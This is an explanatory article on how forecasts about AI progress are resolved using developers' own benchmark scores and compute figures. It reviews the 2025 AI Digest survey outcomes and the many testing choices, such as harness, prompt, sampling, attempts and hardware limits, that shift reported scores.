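# Settling AI forecasts on developers' own benchmark scores and compute figures

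## What does it mean to settle a forecast on a developer's own figure?

Forecasting platforms, expert surveys and prediction markets collect people's probabilities for future events and later check them against what happened. Forecasts about progress in artificial intelligence often concern a number, such as the best score any model reaches on a test by a given date or the amount of computation used to train the largest model. The company that built the model is often the first to publish that number, and sometimes the only one. If the question is settled on the published figure, the developer has supplied the answer to a question about its own product. Forecasters gain or lose points, and in some markets money, based on that answer.

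In forecasting, a question's "resolution" is the official decision on how it turned out. A question can "resolve" yes, no, or to a value.

### The parts of a question

Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question on a prediction market that runs mainly on virtual currency, has all the usual parts. The event is the highest score any AI system reaches on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and traders bet on ranges such as 60–70%. The deadline is December 31, 2026. The resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts, allow an AI system to use tools. They exclude a score if software graded several attempts and kept the best one, or if the computing cost more than paying a person to do the same work. For the resolution source, the publication that decides the outcome, the rules give only the highest "reported" accuracy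 and don't say who must report it. As a fallback, if Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains FrontierMath, releases an updated version of similar difficulty, that version decides the outcome.

Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), by comparison, concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions across more than 100 subjects. It is settled on the score shown on the Center for AI Safety's public dashboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on the closing day. This avoids arguments about whose number counts, but the question's text includes no fallback in case the dashboard disappears.

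People who write rules for settling forecasts try to leave the judge as little discretion as possible. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from Metaculus, one of the largest forecasting platforms, recommends the Clairvoyance Test, which it associates with the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" is hard to settle this way. "Will a company report a score above 80%?" passes easily, which is a large part of its appeal, but we may still learn rather little about the model from the answer.

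### Who decides

Only Metaculus' administrators can resolve a question on the site. They treat the criteria somewhat like a contract and follow the written text where they can. If the facts remain unclear, they resolve the question as "ambiguous". If the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them, they annul it. Nobody receives a score in either case. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the platform's historical annulment rate at about 8%. A recent example is the FrontierMath Tier 4 part of Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*.

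The organisers of an expert survey usually decide how its questions resolve. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was in charge of both the resolutions and the scoring method for the survey on AI progress in 2025 run by the website AI Digest, which had 421 respondents. He kept his own entry anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, as he explained in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Manifold copied several of the survey's questions, and Lifland again has the final say on the 2026 FrontierMath market described above.

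Polymarket is a prediction market where winning shares pay one dollar and losing shares pay nothing. To settle most of its markets, it lets anyone propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Anyone else then has two hours to challenge the proposal with a bond of the same size. A challenge opens a new round of proposals. If someone disputes that round too, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer, and the whole process takes four to six days.

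Administrators, survey organisers and token holders all settle forecasts by looking up a figure that somebody else produced. Their procedures make it far easier to correct a misreading of the source than an error in the source itself.

### Benchmarks and training compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from real projects on GitHub, and a model solves one if its changes to the code pass automatic tests. For FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns its answer. Epoch AI has published twelve of the problems and reports scores on the private remainder, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset. Anyone with the tasks and the model can run a benchmark, so a model may have a self-reported score from its developer and an independent score from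 someone else. The two can differ even when both are reported honestly, because the result also depends on the harness (the prompts, tools and limits around the model). Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes a benchmark site that gathers figures from developers and third parties along with Epoch's own.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Forecasters track it because more compute, power and data have consistently produced better models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Some regulation also uses compute thresholds; Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) concerns a threshold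 of 10²⁷ FLOP, with a deadline of June 1, 2027. When that question opened in September 2025, the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the threshold. Epoch also estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling around every five months. If that trend continues, a run of the required size before the deadline looks quite likely. It is less clear whether outsiders will know about it, since developers often keep the exact figure secret and nobody can determine it from a finished model.

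### Capability, measurement and announcement

"Will a model reach 80% on this benchmark by December?" sounds like one question. It could be any of three:

- **Capability:** can the model do the tasks, whether or not anybody has checked?
- **Measurement:** would an independent test, run under stated conditions, show a score above 80%?
- **Announcement:** will the developer publish such a score before the deadline?

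Question writers sometimes choose explicitly. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier market on the same benchmark, accepted only results on Epoch AI's page, with one attempt per problem, so its traders were forecasting Epoch's measurement. If a Metaculus author has not chosen, Metaculus assumes by default that the question is about the "true answer" and treats the named source as an approximation to it. The platform's examples are the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic over, where the declaration is itself the event, and NASA naming the hottest year on record, where people care about the temperature.

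Some questions in the AI Digest survey depended only on what a company announced. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists questions on whether an AI system would "be reported by OpenAI" as reaching certain levels on the company's own risk scale. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the scale and dropped the persuasion category, so the question about persuasion could no longer be settled, however persuasive the models had become. Binksmith and colleagues expected the same to happen to the question on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but the final results list it as a yes.

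Forecasters can also interpret the same question differently without anyone noticing. On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 cybersecurity tasks, the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62% and the outcome was 82%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* offers two guesses at the reason, based on a few dozen written rationales. Some respondents had not extrapolated from the trend on existing benchmarks. Many others thought developers would prefer not to publish a high score because it would look like evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The median therefore combines these forecasts of what developers would publish with any forecasts based only on the models' skill.

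Among the traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* the disagreement came into the open. OpenAI had announced 32% for its model o3-mini, using its own harness, and by one trader's account this was more than double what Epoch AI had found. That trader thought the company's number meaningless for comparison, like an exam result from a candidate with unlimited time and internet access. Another replied that the harness is part of the AI system, and that what the whole system can do matters more than what the bare model does under Epoch's settings. I.e., one wanted a standard measurement and the other was defending a claim about capability. Both positions are reasonable, and the phrase "best performance" in the title could not decide between them. (The market's rules left the decision to AI Digest.)

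The gap between what happened and what the settling source reports is older than AI forecasting. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an article from the research group Rethink Priorities, describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one in time, but the market resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which did not come.

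### What a wrong resolution costs

A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a model will pass a threshold, and it does. If the question resolves yes, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it wrongly resolves no, because the source was wrong or did not report the result, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

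The error also reverses the forecasters' ranking. A rival who said 60% scores 0.16 when the question resolves correctly and 0.36 when it does not, so the better-informed forecaster wins by 0.15 in the first case and loses by 0.45 in the second.

These are large amounts by the standards of the field. When Bosse and colleagues had AI models forecast 1,499 questions, Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 averaged 0.149. If one in every fifty-odd questions resolved wrongly against a 90% forecast, the forecaster's average would rise by as much as the gap between the two models. Other scoring rules can be harsher. Metaculus uses scores based on the logarithm of the probability, which set no upper limit on the penalty for a confident forecast on the wrong side, whereas a Brier score never exceeds 1. A Polymarket trader who paid 90 cents for a share that wrongly resolves to zero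 loses the 90 cents.

### What to forecast when the source can err

A sensible forecaster will take the source's errors into account beforehand. Let r be the chance that the question *resolves* yes, and p the probability that the forecaster reports. The expected Brier score is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²

The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − r), so the score is best at p = r. The scoring rule therefore rewards forecasters for giving their honest probability for the resolution, which may differ from their probability for the event.

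To get from one to the other, the forecaster needs three quantities: the chance q that the model truly passes, the chance a that the developer reports a pass when it does, and the chance b that the developer reports a pass when it does not. Then

r = q × a + (1 − q) × b

In an example with invented numbers, a model has a 30% chance of truly passing. The developer reports a pass 95% of the time when the model truly passes and 20% of the time when it doesn't, perhaps because its harness is more lenient than the one the question writer had in mind. If the question settles on the developer's report, the right forecast is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 42.5%. A forecaster who instead gives 30%, the chance that the model truly passes, can expect a worse Brier score, 0.260 rather than 0.244.

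That is a small loss for the forecaster. I think the problem is more serious for the reader. Someone who takes 42.5% as the chance that the model can do the tasks overestimates that chance by 12.5 percentage points, and cannot work back to 30% without knowing both error rates. With these numbers, about one yes resolution in three would also be false, because true passes make up only 28.5 of the 42.5 points.

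Withheld results lower the forecast instead. If the developer never claimed a false pass but published only half of its true ones, a forecaster with the same 30% belief should forecast 15%. The respondents who expected companies to hide their Cybench results adjusted their forecasts in this way, but by too much.

The formula assumes that the judge copies the developer's figure, but judges often filter it first. The AI Digest survey, for example, refused to count OpenAI's 71.7% for an early version of o3 on SWE-bench Verified, because its organisers understood it to be the best of five attempts. When the judge filters figures, the rates a and b describe the developer and the judge together. Annulment needs a further correction. Annulled questions drop out of the scoring, so the forecaster should report the chance that a question resolves yes given that it is not annulled.

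### Why question writers use developers' figures at all

Developers' own figures are quick to look up, free and often the only ones available. Developers commonly publish benchmark scores when they announce a model; according to Epoch AI, Anthropic often leads with SWE-bench Verified. Looking up such a score takes a volunteer or a small staff little time, which matters on a platform like Metaculus, whose guidelines rule out most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Running the benchmark again requires access to the model, money for computing and people who know how to set it up.

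Independent testing is also incomplete. The survey's 2025 result for RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, used Gemini 3 Pro's scores on only five of them, and Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have done better if anyone had tested them. Even when an independent result exists, a question writer may miss it. During the survey, Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

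## What has happened when such questions came due?

All eleven questions in AI Digest's 2025 survey came due on December 31, 2025, and ten now have an outcome. Respondents generally forecast the benchmark scores well. The figures used to settle those questions had some problems, only some of which developers caused.

### The 2025 survey

The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Of its eleven questions, five were about benchmark scores, four were about the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its own models, and the other two were about AI companies' revenue and public worry about technology. AI Digest found its respondents mostly through X and its own newsletter, so they were hardly typical of the public. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

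In late December OpenAI announced o3, with scores far above the previous best on some of the survey's benchmarks. Of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard, AI Futures Project counts 138 who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it.

Developers supplied at least two of the five deciding figures. The outcome for SWE-bench Verified, 80.9%, matches the score in ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and labelled the few that third parties ran. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, noted in a review of her predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic also ran the test that settled the survey's Cybench question. For FrontierMath, the organisers used Epoch AI's evaluation.

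| Benchmark | Best score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | Basis of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Gemini 3 Pro on five of seven tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Same figure as Claude Opus 4.5's launch score |
| Cybench | 35% | no change | 62% | 82% | Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.5 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | no change | 60% | 72.6%, first given as 66.3% | Apparently the benchmark's public leaderboard |
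| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI's evaluation |

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Between 127 and 149 people gave a valid range for each benchmark. The share of ranges that contained the outcome was lowest on Cybench, at 70%, and highest on SWE-bench Verified, at 87%. It averaged 81% over the five benchmarks, close to the 80% expected. Five outcomes are not many, but the result counts in favour of such questions, since people could forecast the figures and were about as unsure as they should have been.

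### Starting points that moved

Luck partly explains why the FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect. The best score was 2% when the survey opened. After OpenAI's announcement, the organisers raised it to 24% and marked the new figure as unconfirmed. Their rules excluded any system that cost more than paying a person for the same work. Nobody outside OpenAI could be sure what o3 had cost, and the organisers had interpolated the 24% from cost estimates. The outcome a year later came from Epoch AI, whose own tests had put o3 at 18.7% at most.

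The median forecast was roughly 30 points below the eventual outcome before the announcement and roughly 10 points above it afterwards. The combined median of 40% lies between two groups that both missed. Manifold had to open a second FrontierMath market with higher answer bands because o3 had already exceeded the first set. The second market closed at 38% for a score of 65% or more and only 12% for the correct band, 40 to 45%.

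So forecasters overreacted to a developer's claim, but it still brought their forecasts much closer to the outcome. Anyone who had ignored the claim until an independent test appeared would probably have done worse.

The organisers did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but some respondents still used it to argue that scores would soon be close to the maximum. Others were still reasoning from 55%. The year's gain also depends on the starting point. It was 19 points from 62%, which Binksmith and colleagues give as the best acceptable score in December 2024, but nine points from 71.7%.

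The revenue question had a similar problem. Its starting figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together was $4.7 billion a year, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. Epoch AI thinks the true total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Respondents forecast $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. A better starting figure would have narrowed that gap without closing it.

### Tests that left tasks out

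The RE-Bench question covered the benchmark's original seven tasks, but the organisers settled it on five. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The model averaged 1.13 on the five tasks, close to the median forecast of 1.1. To average 1.1 on all seven, it would have needed an average of about 1.0 on the other two. If it had made no progress on those two, its overall average would have been 0.81.

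Which two tasks are missing also matters, because some leave much more room for improvement than others. The survey's estimated ceilings range from 1.25 to 2.53 across tasks. Because of the missing tasks and the possibility that stronger models went untested, the true best score could be above or below 1.13, so the close match with the forecast is weak evidence that respondents understood the benchmark.

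Leaving out a Cybench task did less harm. Anthropic had set up only 39 of the 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%. If it had attempted the last task, it would have scored either 80% or 82.5%. Both scores fall in the 75 to 85% answer band of Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, so the missing task could not have changed that question's outcome.

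Many respondents had expected developers to keep high Cybench scores to themselves. But Anthropic had tracked the benchmark for over a year and published its results, pointing to a "striking improvement" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a question asks for the best score by any model, the outcome will be high even if only one developer publishes, provided that its model is close to the best. Forecasters should therefore have considered the developer most willing to publish, rather than how secretive a typical developer would be. This doesn't apply to a question about a named company's model, which depends on that company publishing its score.

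### OSWorld

OSWorld consists of everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The survey's question had been about the original version, but in July 2025 the maintainers at XLANG replaced it with OSWorld-Verified after addressing more than 300 issues.

The Manifold market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* copied the survey's question. One trader objected to counting scores from the new version of the benchmark. Eli Lifland, who had the final say, agreed at that point that the market should be settled on the original version. He planned to ask the benchmark's authors for a score on it and, if they had none, to use his best guess or annul the question.

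A best guess would have been difficult to defend. Another trader compared the two versions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had risen from 26–28% on the original to about 36% on the new one, while OpenAI's computer-using agent had fallen from as much as 36% to about 31%. Because scores had moved in both directions, no single correction could convert scores on one version into scores on the other. The organisers seem to have eventually accepted the new version.

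Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The traders' comments suggest it did so because the leaderboard's default view covered foundation models working alone, whereas the question allowed any AI system, including one with elaborate software around the model. One trader noticed this and checked whether the leading system broke the rule against grading several attempts and keeping the best. He decided it did not, because the system explored several lines of action but finished only one, and had no access to the grader while choosing.

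Neither figure need have been wrong, but the change had large effects. The median forecaster's error doubled from 6.3 points to 12.6. On Manifold, 66.3% would have paid the people who bet on 60–70%, and the later figure paid those who bet on 70–80%. The human average on the original tasks was 72.4%, so a question about whether AI would overtake people on OSWorld might have changed from no to yes. (Traders in the cash-prize version never got this far. Manifold closed its cash-prize markets early in 2025 and settled this one partially, long before there was an outcome.)

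### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI's risk scale ran from low to critical. The survey's four questions were about whether the company would report a higher level for cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Two resolved early, when OpenAI rated its Deep Research tool as a medium cybersecurity risk and o3-mini as a medium autonomy risk. A parallel Metaculus question with six forecasters, *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025*, also resolved yes.

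OpenAI left persuasion out of its new scale in April 2025 and planned to deal with the risk by other means, including restrictions on political campaigning with its products. Respondents had given a median chance of 40% that the persuasion level would rise to high, and no one can now score that forecast. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions could still be settled, partly by luck, because OpenAI had reported both increases before it changed the scale.

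The question on chemical, biological and nuclear threats was harder to decide. OpenAI's new framework kept a category for biological and chemical capabilities, with its own threshold. The organisers still resolved the question yes. Epoch AI thought GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition of high risk, because it could give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

That seems a fair reading, but it hurt forecasters' scores. The median forecast had been 30%, which on a yes outcome gives a Brier score of 0.49, nearly twice the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. If the organisers had left the question unscored, as they expected to in May, the same forecast would not have affected anyone's score. The judgement about whether OpenAI's new category was close enough to its old one affected the score more than most differences in skill between forecasters.

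### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model of its own had scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's solutions.

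A proof is easier to check afterwards than most benchmark answers, since any competent mathematician can read it. But both companies scored exactly at the gold threshold, so either would have missed gold if graders had deducted one more point. For a question about whether *any* AI would reach gold, OpenAI's choice of graders made little difference, because Google DeepMind's officially marked result was enough. A question about OpenAI alone would have depended on whether the rules required official marking.

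The achievement named in a question can affect the answer more than the choice of grader. None of the models solved problem 6, usually the hardest of the set, so "Will an AI win gold?" and "Will an AI solve the hardest problem?" would have had opposite answers in 2025, even if everyone accepted every mark.

Cotra chose the harder condition for 2026 and gave it about an 80% chance. *Hurtling through 2026*, a follow-up to her forecasts, reports that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 in July 2026, and so counts the condition as met. With a perfect score, it doesn't matter which problem was hardest. Readers still need to know who marked the work, although one lenient grader could not have changed the answer when several systems got full marks. For another of Cotra's forecasts, on whether AI could write a long and good text adventure game, the follow-up cites the agreement of two AI models,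 Sol and Fable, that it had not yet come true, so developers' products were helping to judge a forecast about what such products can do.

### Other graded forecasts

Before the survey's results were in, some of its organisers had made separate predictions in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The predicted score on SWE-bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

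Seven of the fifteen individual predictions concerned computation, and the graders had much less evidence for judging these. Their best guess was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they described their uncertainty as extremely wide because companies disclose so little. The forecasters could compare a benchmark prediction with a published score, but they had to estimate the actual size of the largest training run.

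Metaculus has a larger record, a review of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. Its community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207 on them, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Forecasters did better still on 88 questions with numerical answers. But the review mixes technical questions with ones about law, funding and company strategy, so it can't show whether forecasts are more or less accurate on questions that depend on developers' figures. A reader asked Metaculus for the data and code, pointing out that the platform had a conflict of interest in judging its own forecasts, which is much the same objection people make to self-reported benchmark scores.

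Looser predictions leave even more to the grader's judgment. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 "across a range of reasoning benchmarks", but did not set a number. It counts the prediction as correct, citing DeepSeek-R1's results on three benchmarks.

More evidence will come from the 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey and from the monthly questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) as they come due.

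### Four kinds of failure

Sometimes no figure exists when the question comes due, as with OpenAI's persuasion level. Question writers who avoid developers' figures for fear that they will disappear may face the same problem with independent measurements. For 2026, Cotra forecast the length of the longest task that a model would complete half the time in tests by the evaluation organisation METR, measured by how long a human expert needs. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave about a one-in-five chance that the answer would be too long for METR to measure accurately.

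In other cases the judge has two figures for what looks like the same thing. The survey settled its Cybench question on 82% for Claude Opus 4.5. A later summary of Anthropic's results, *Cybench*, gives the same model 89%, averaged over 30 trials on each of 35 tasks. If the judge had used 89%, Manifold's market would have paid out on a different band. The model's score on all 40 tasks could have been anywhere from 78% to 90%, depending on how it did on the five omitted tasks. The later figure is based on more trials but covers less of the benchmark, so it isn't obviously the better one for a question about all 40 tasks.

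Developers can revise a figure after people have started to rely on it. In the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic replaced a chart of results on public test problems from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, with one showing the benchmark organisers' results on problems that were not public. It also lowered one score from 70.7% to 70.6% in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a change that could only matter to a question with a threshold between the two. METR, which is not a developer, also revised its set of tasks, and AI Futures Project had to adjust its grading of *AI 2027* to match.

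**A redefined category** is the hardest problem to spot, because there may still be a number under a familiar name. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 at first listed results for "OSWorld", and the company later changed every mention to "OSWorld-Verified". After xAI acquired the social network X, the combined company's revenue would have included a business unrelated to the survey's revenue question, so the organisers decided to estimate the AI part themselves.

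No published count shows how common each kind is. Metaculus annuls about 8% of questions across all subjects, and that figure includes only questions the judges gave up on. By that measure, the AI Digest survey had one failure in eleven questions. The questions on RE-Bench, Cybench, OSWorld and chemical and biological threats count as ordinary resolutions, even though the organisers had to accept an incomplete test or a changed definition for each.

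## What determines a benchmark score besides the model?

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the same section of the model's system card, Anthropic gave a second figure of 81.4%, from runs with a few extra sentences in the prompt. These told the model to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, to write its own tests before starting, and to find the root cause of each problem. If someone had asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 would reach 81%, the answer would have depended on which figure the judge accepted.

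The prompt is only one of the choices a tester makes when running a benchmark and reporting the score. Some choices barely affect the score, but others can change it by more than the difference between leading models' scores.

### Tasks, prompt and sampling settings

A score depends on which version of the benchmark the tester uses. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired 28 of them and released the result as version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 combinations of model and harness, but the ranking hardly changed. A new version is therefore more likely to change the answer to "Will any model reach 80%?" than the answer to "Which model will be best?"

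Testers also leave out tasks that don't run properly on their own machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch itself uses 484. Leaving out the other 16 would raise a model's score by 3.2 points if it solved all 484 and would have failed all 16. The real effect seems to be much smaller. When Epoch removed the same 16 tasks from another group's results for GPT-5 Mini, the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%.

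The wording of the prompt and the sampling settings can also affect the score. A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, drawing each one at random from a weighted list. The "temperature" setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model should always take the most likely token. Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each program worded the instructions differently, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch then ran one of OpenAI's open models with various prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%, but runs with identical settings varied about as much.

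Temperature can matter more on longer tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. A similar comparison showed no significant difference for Devstral-2, another open model.

### The harness

On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness (the software around the model) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI. Epoch considers the harness the most important choice in running tests of this kind. Earlier models were at least as sensitive. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) says a good harness can raise a score by up to 20 points, and cites GPT-4o, which scored 23% with one publicly available harness and 33.2% with another.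 In Brand and Denain's own tests, some models often failed a task because they couldn't use the tools correctly. Developers train models with particular tools, and a model may handle unfamiliar ones badly.

A developer can choose a harness that favours a competitor's model. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with two harnesses. The model scored 57.5% with Terminus-2, which Anthropic also used for Claude, and 64.7% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. Anthropic put the higher score in its comparison table, next to 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the table had used Terminus-2 for both models, Claude's lead would have been about 8 points instead of 0.7.

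Epoch recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading commercial product, such as Claude Code, for finding out what the best systems can do. Tuning a harness for each model can raise test scores without making the model more useful elsewhere, but a standard harness may fail to show abilities that are available to customers. Independent testers can also change their harnesses. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its harness, token limits and environment for SWE-bench Verified, and scores improved significantly.

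### Attempts and computation

A benchmark score depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task and how many of them must succeed. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt. When Bjarnason and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, the score was 52.9%, and it was 15.5% when all five had to succeed. The 52.9% figure is useful to someone who wants one working fix only if they can tell which attempt worked.

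Developers sometimes use a second model to pick the best attempt without seeing the correct answer. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* describes how Anthropic got the model's highest GPQA score by generating 256 responses to each question and letting a trained scoring model choose one. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news article from the time, compared the resulting 84.8% with 84.6% for Grok 3 beta, based on a majority vote over 64 tries, and 79.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini at a high reasoning setting. Claude and Grok used far more attempts than most customers would pay for, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary use.

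Even with one attempt, the tester has to decide how long the model may work. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum. At low effort it produced 40% fewer tokens. More computation usually helps, but on MCP-Atlas, another benchmark in the same system card, the model scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum. Anthropic put the lower figure in its main table because it had used maximum effort for the other tests.

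### Servers

On coding tests, a model works inside a container, a sealed-off software environment with its own share of a computer's memory and processing power. Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Its servers shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the memory the benchmark recommends for the task, while the leaderboard's servers allowed short overruns.

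Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of one Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six resource limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources reduced container crashes but changed the score no more than chance could explain, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Raising them further added almost 4 points, as the model succeeded with methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software, which works with generous limits but with tight ones uses up the container's memory before the model has written any of its solution.

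The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. Scores rose by 1.54 points when Anthropic increased the memory fivefold, in a test of 227 problems, each run ten times. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. By that standard, its own model's 0.7-point lead over GPT-5.2-Codex means very little. Anthropic ran both on the same kind of server and published the resource limits, but the harnesses differed. Anthropic's tests of its own model also improved a public benchmark, because the maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used its method to set the limits for version 4.0.

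### The grader and the connection to the model

A benchmark score depends partly on how the answers are marked. On GPQA Diamond, a short program marks each answer by looking for a letter in a prescribed format. The open model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in tests by Epoch AI, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often failed to follow the format. Other benchmarks use a second language model to mark the answers or to play a customer the tested model has to help, and the choice of that second model can affect the score considerably.

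A benchmark score depends on what counts as solving a task. SWE-bench counts a task as solved if the AI's code passes automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had software maintainers review AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a project's code) that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. The same work would therefore score lower if solutions also needed the maintainers' approval.

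The score also depends on the online service through which the tester reaches the model. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test. Many companies host open models, and Epoch AI found that some returned empty answers or cut answers off early. In one case the host never received the setting for how hard the model should reason, so all three reasoning levels performed the same. Such faults affect new models most, and forecasters often want a score for a new model quickly.

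These faults mostly push scores down, and the developer is well placed to avoid them because it knows which interface its model needs and can reserve hardware for the test. That is a good reason to use its figures, at least if the question is what the model can do under good conditions.

### From the test to the announcement

Developers have changed their methods between releases. For SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet tools for planning, running commands and editing files. For Claude 4 it removed the planning tool, turned off extended reasoning and went from 489 tasks to all 500. It averaged five runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, and five for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI used the same 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards and averaged four runs for that model. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3, apparently on all 500 tasks.

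There is no obvious pattern of developers choosing methods that raise their scores. Removing a tool could lower a score, and averaging more runs only makes it more precise. But the changes make small differences between releases hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points less than Claude Opus 4.5, but its score came from a different reasoning setting and five times as many runs. Someone who wrote a forecasting question after one release could not have known which method the developer would use for the next.

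Most readers see the number without much of this detail. Anthropic's product page *The best AI for developers* advertised 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no description of the method next to it. Brand and Denain give 62.3% for the same model without a custom harness. A question with a threshold of 65% or 70% could have resolved either way, depending on which score the judge found.

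### Two scores on the same day

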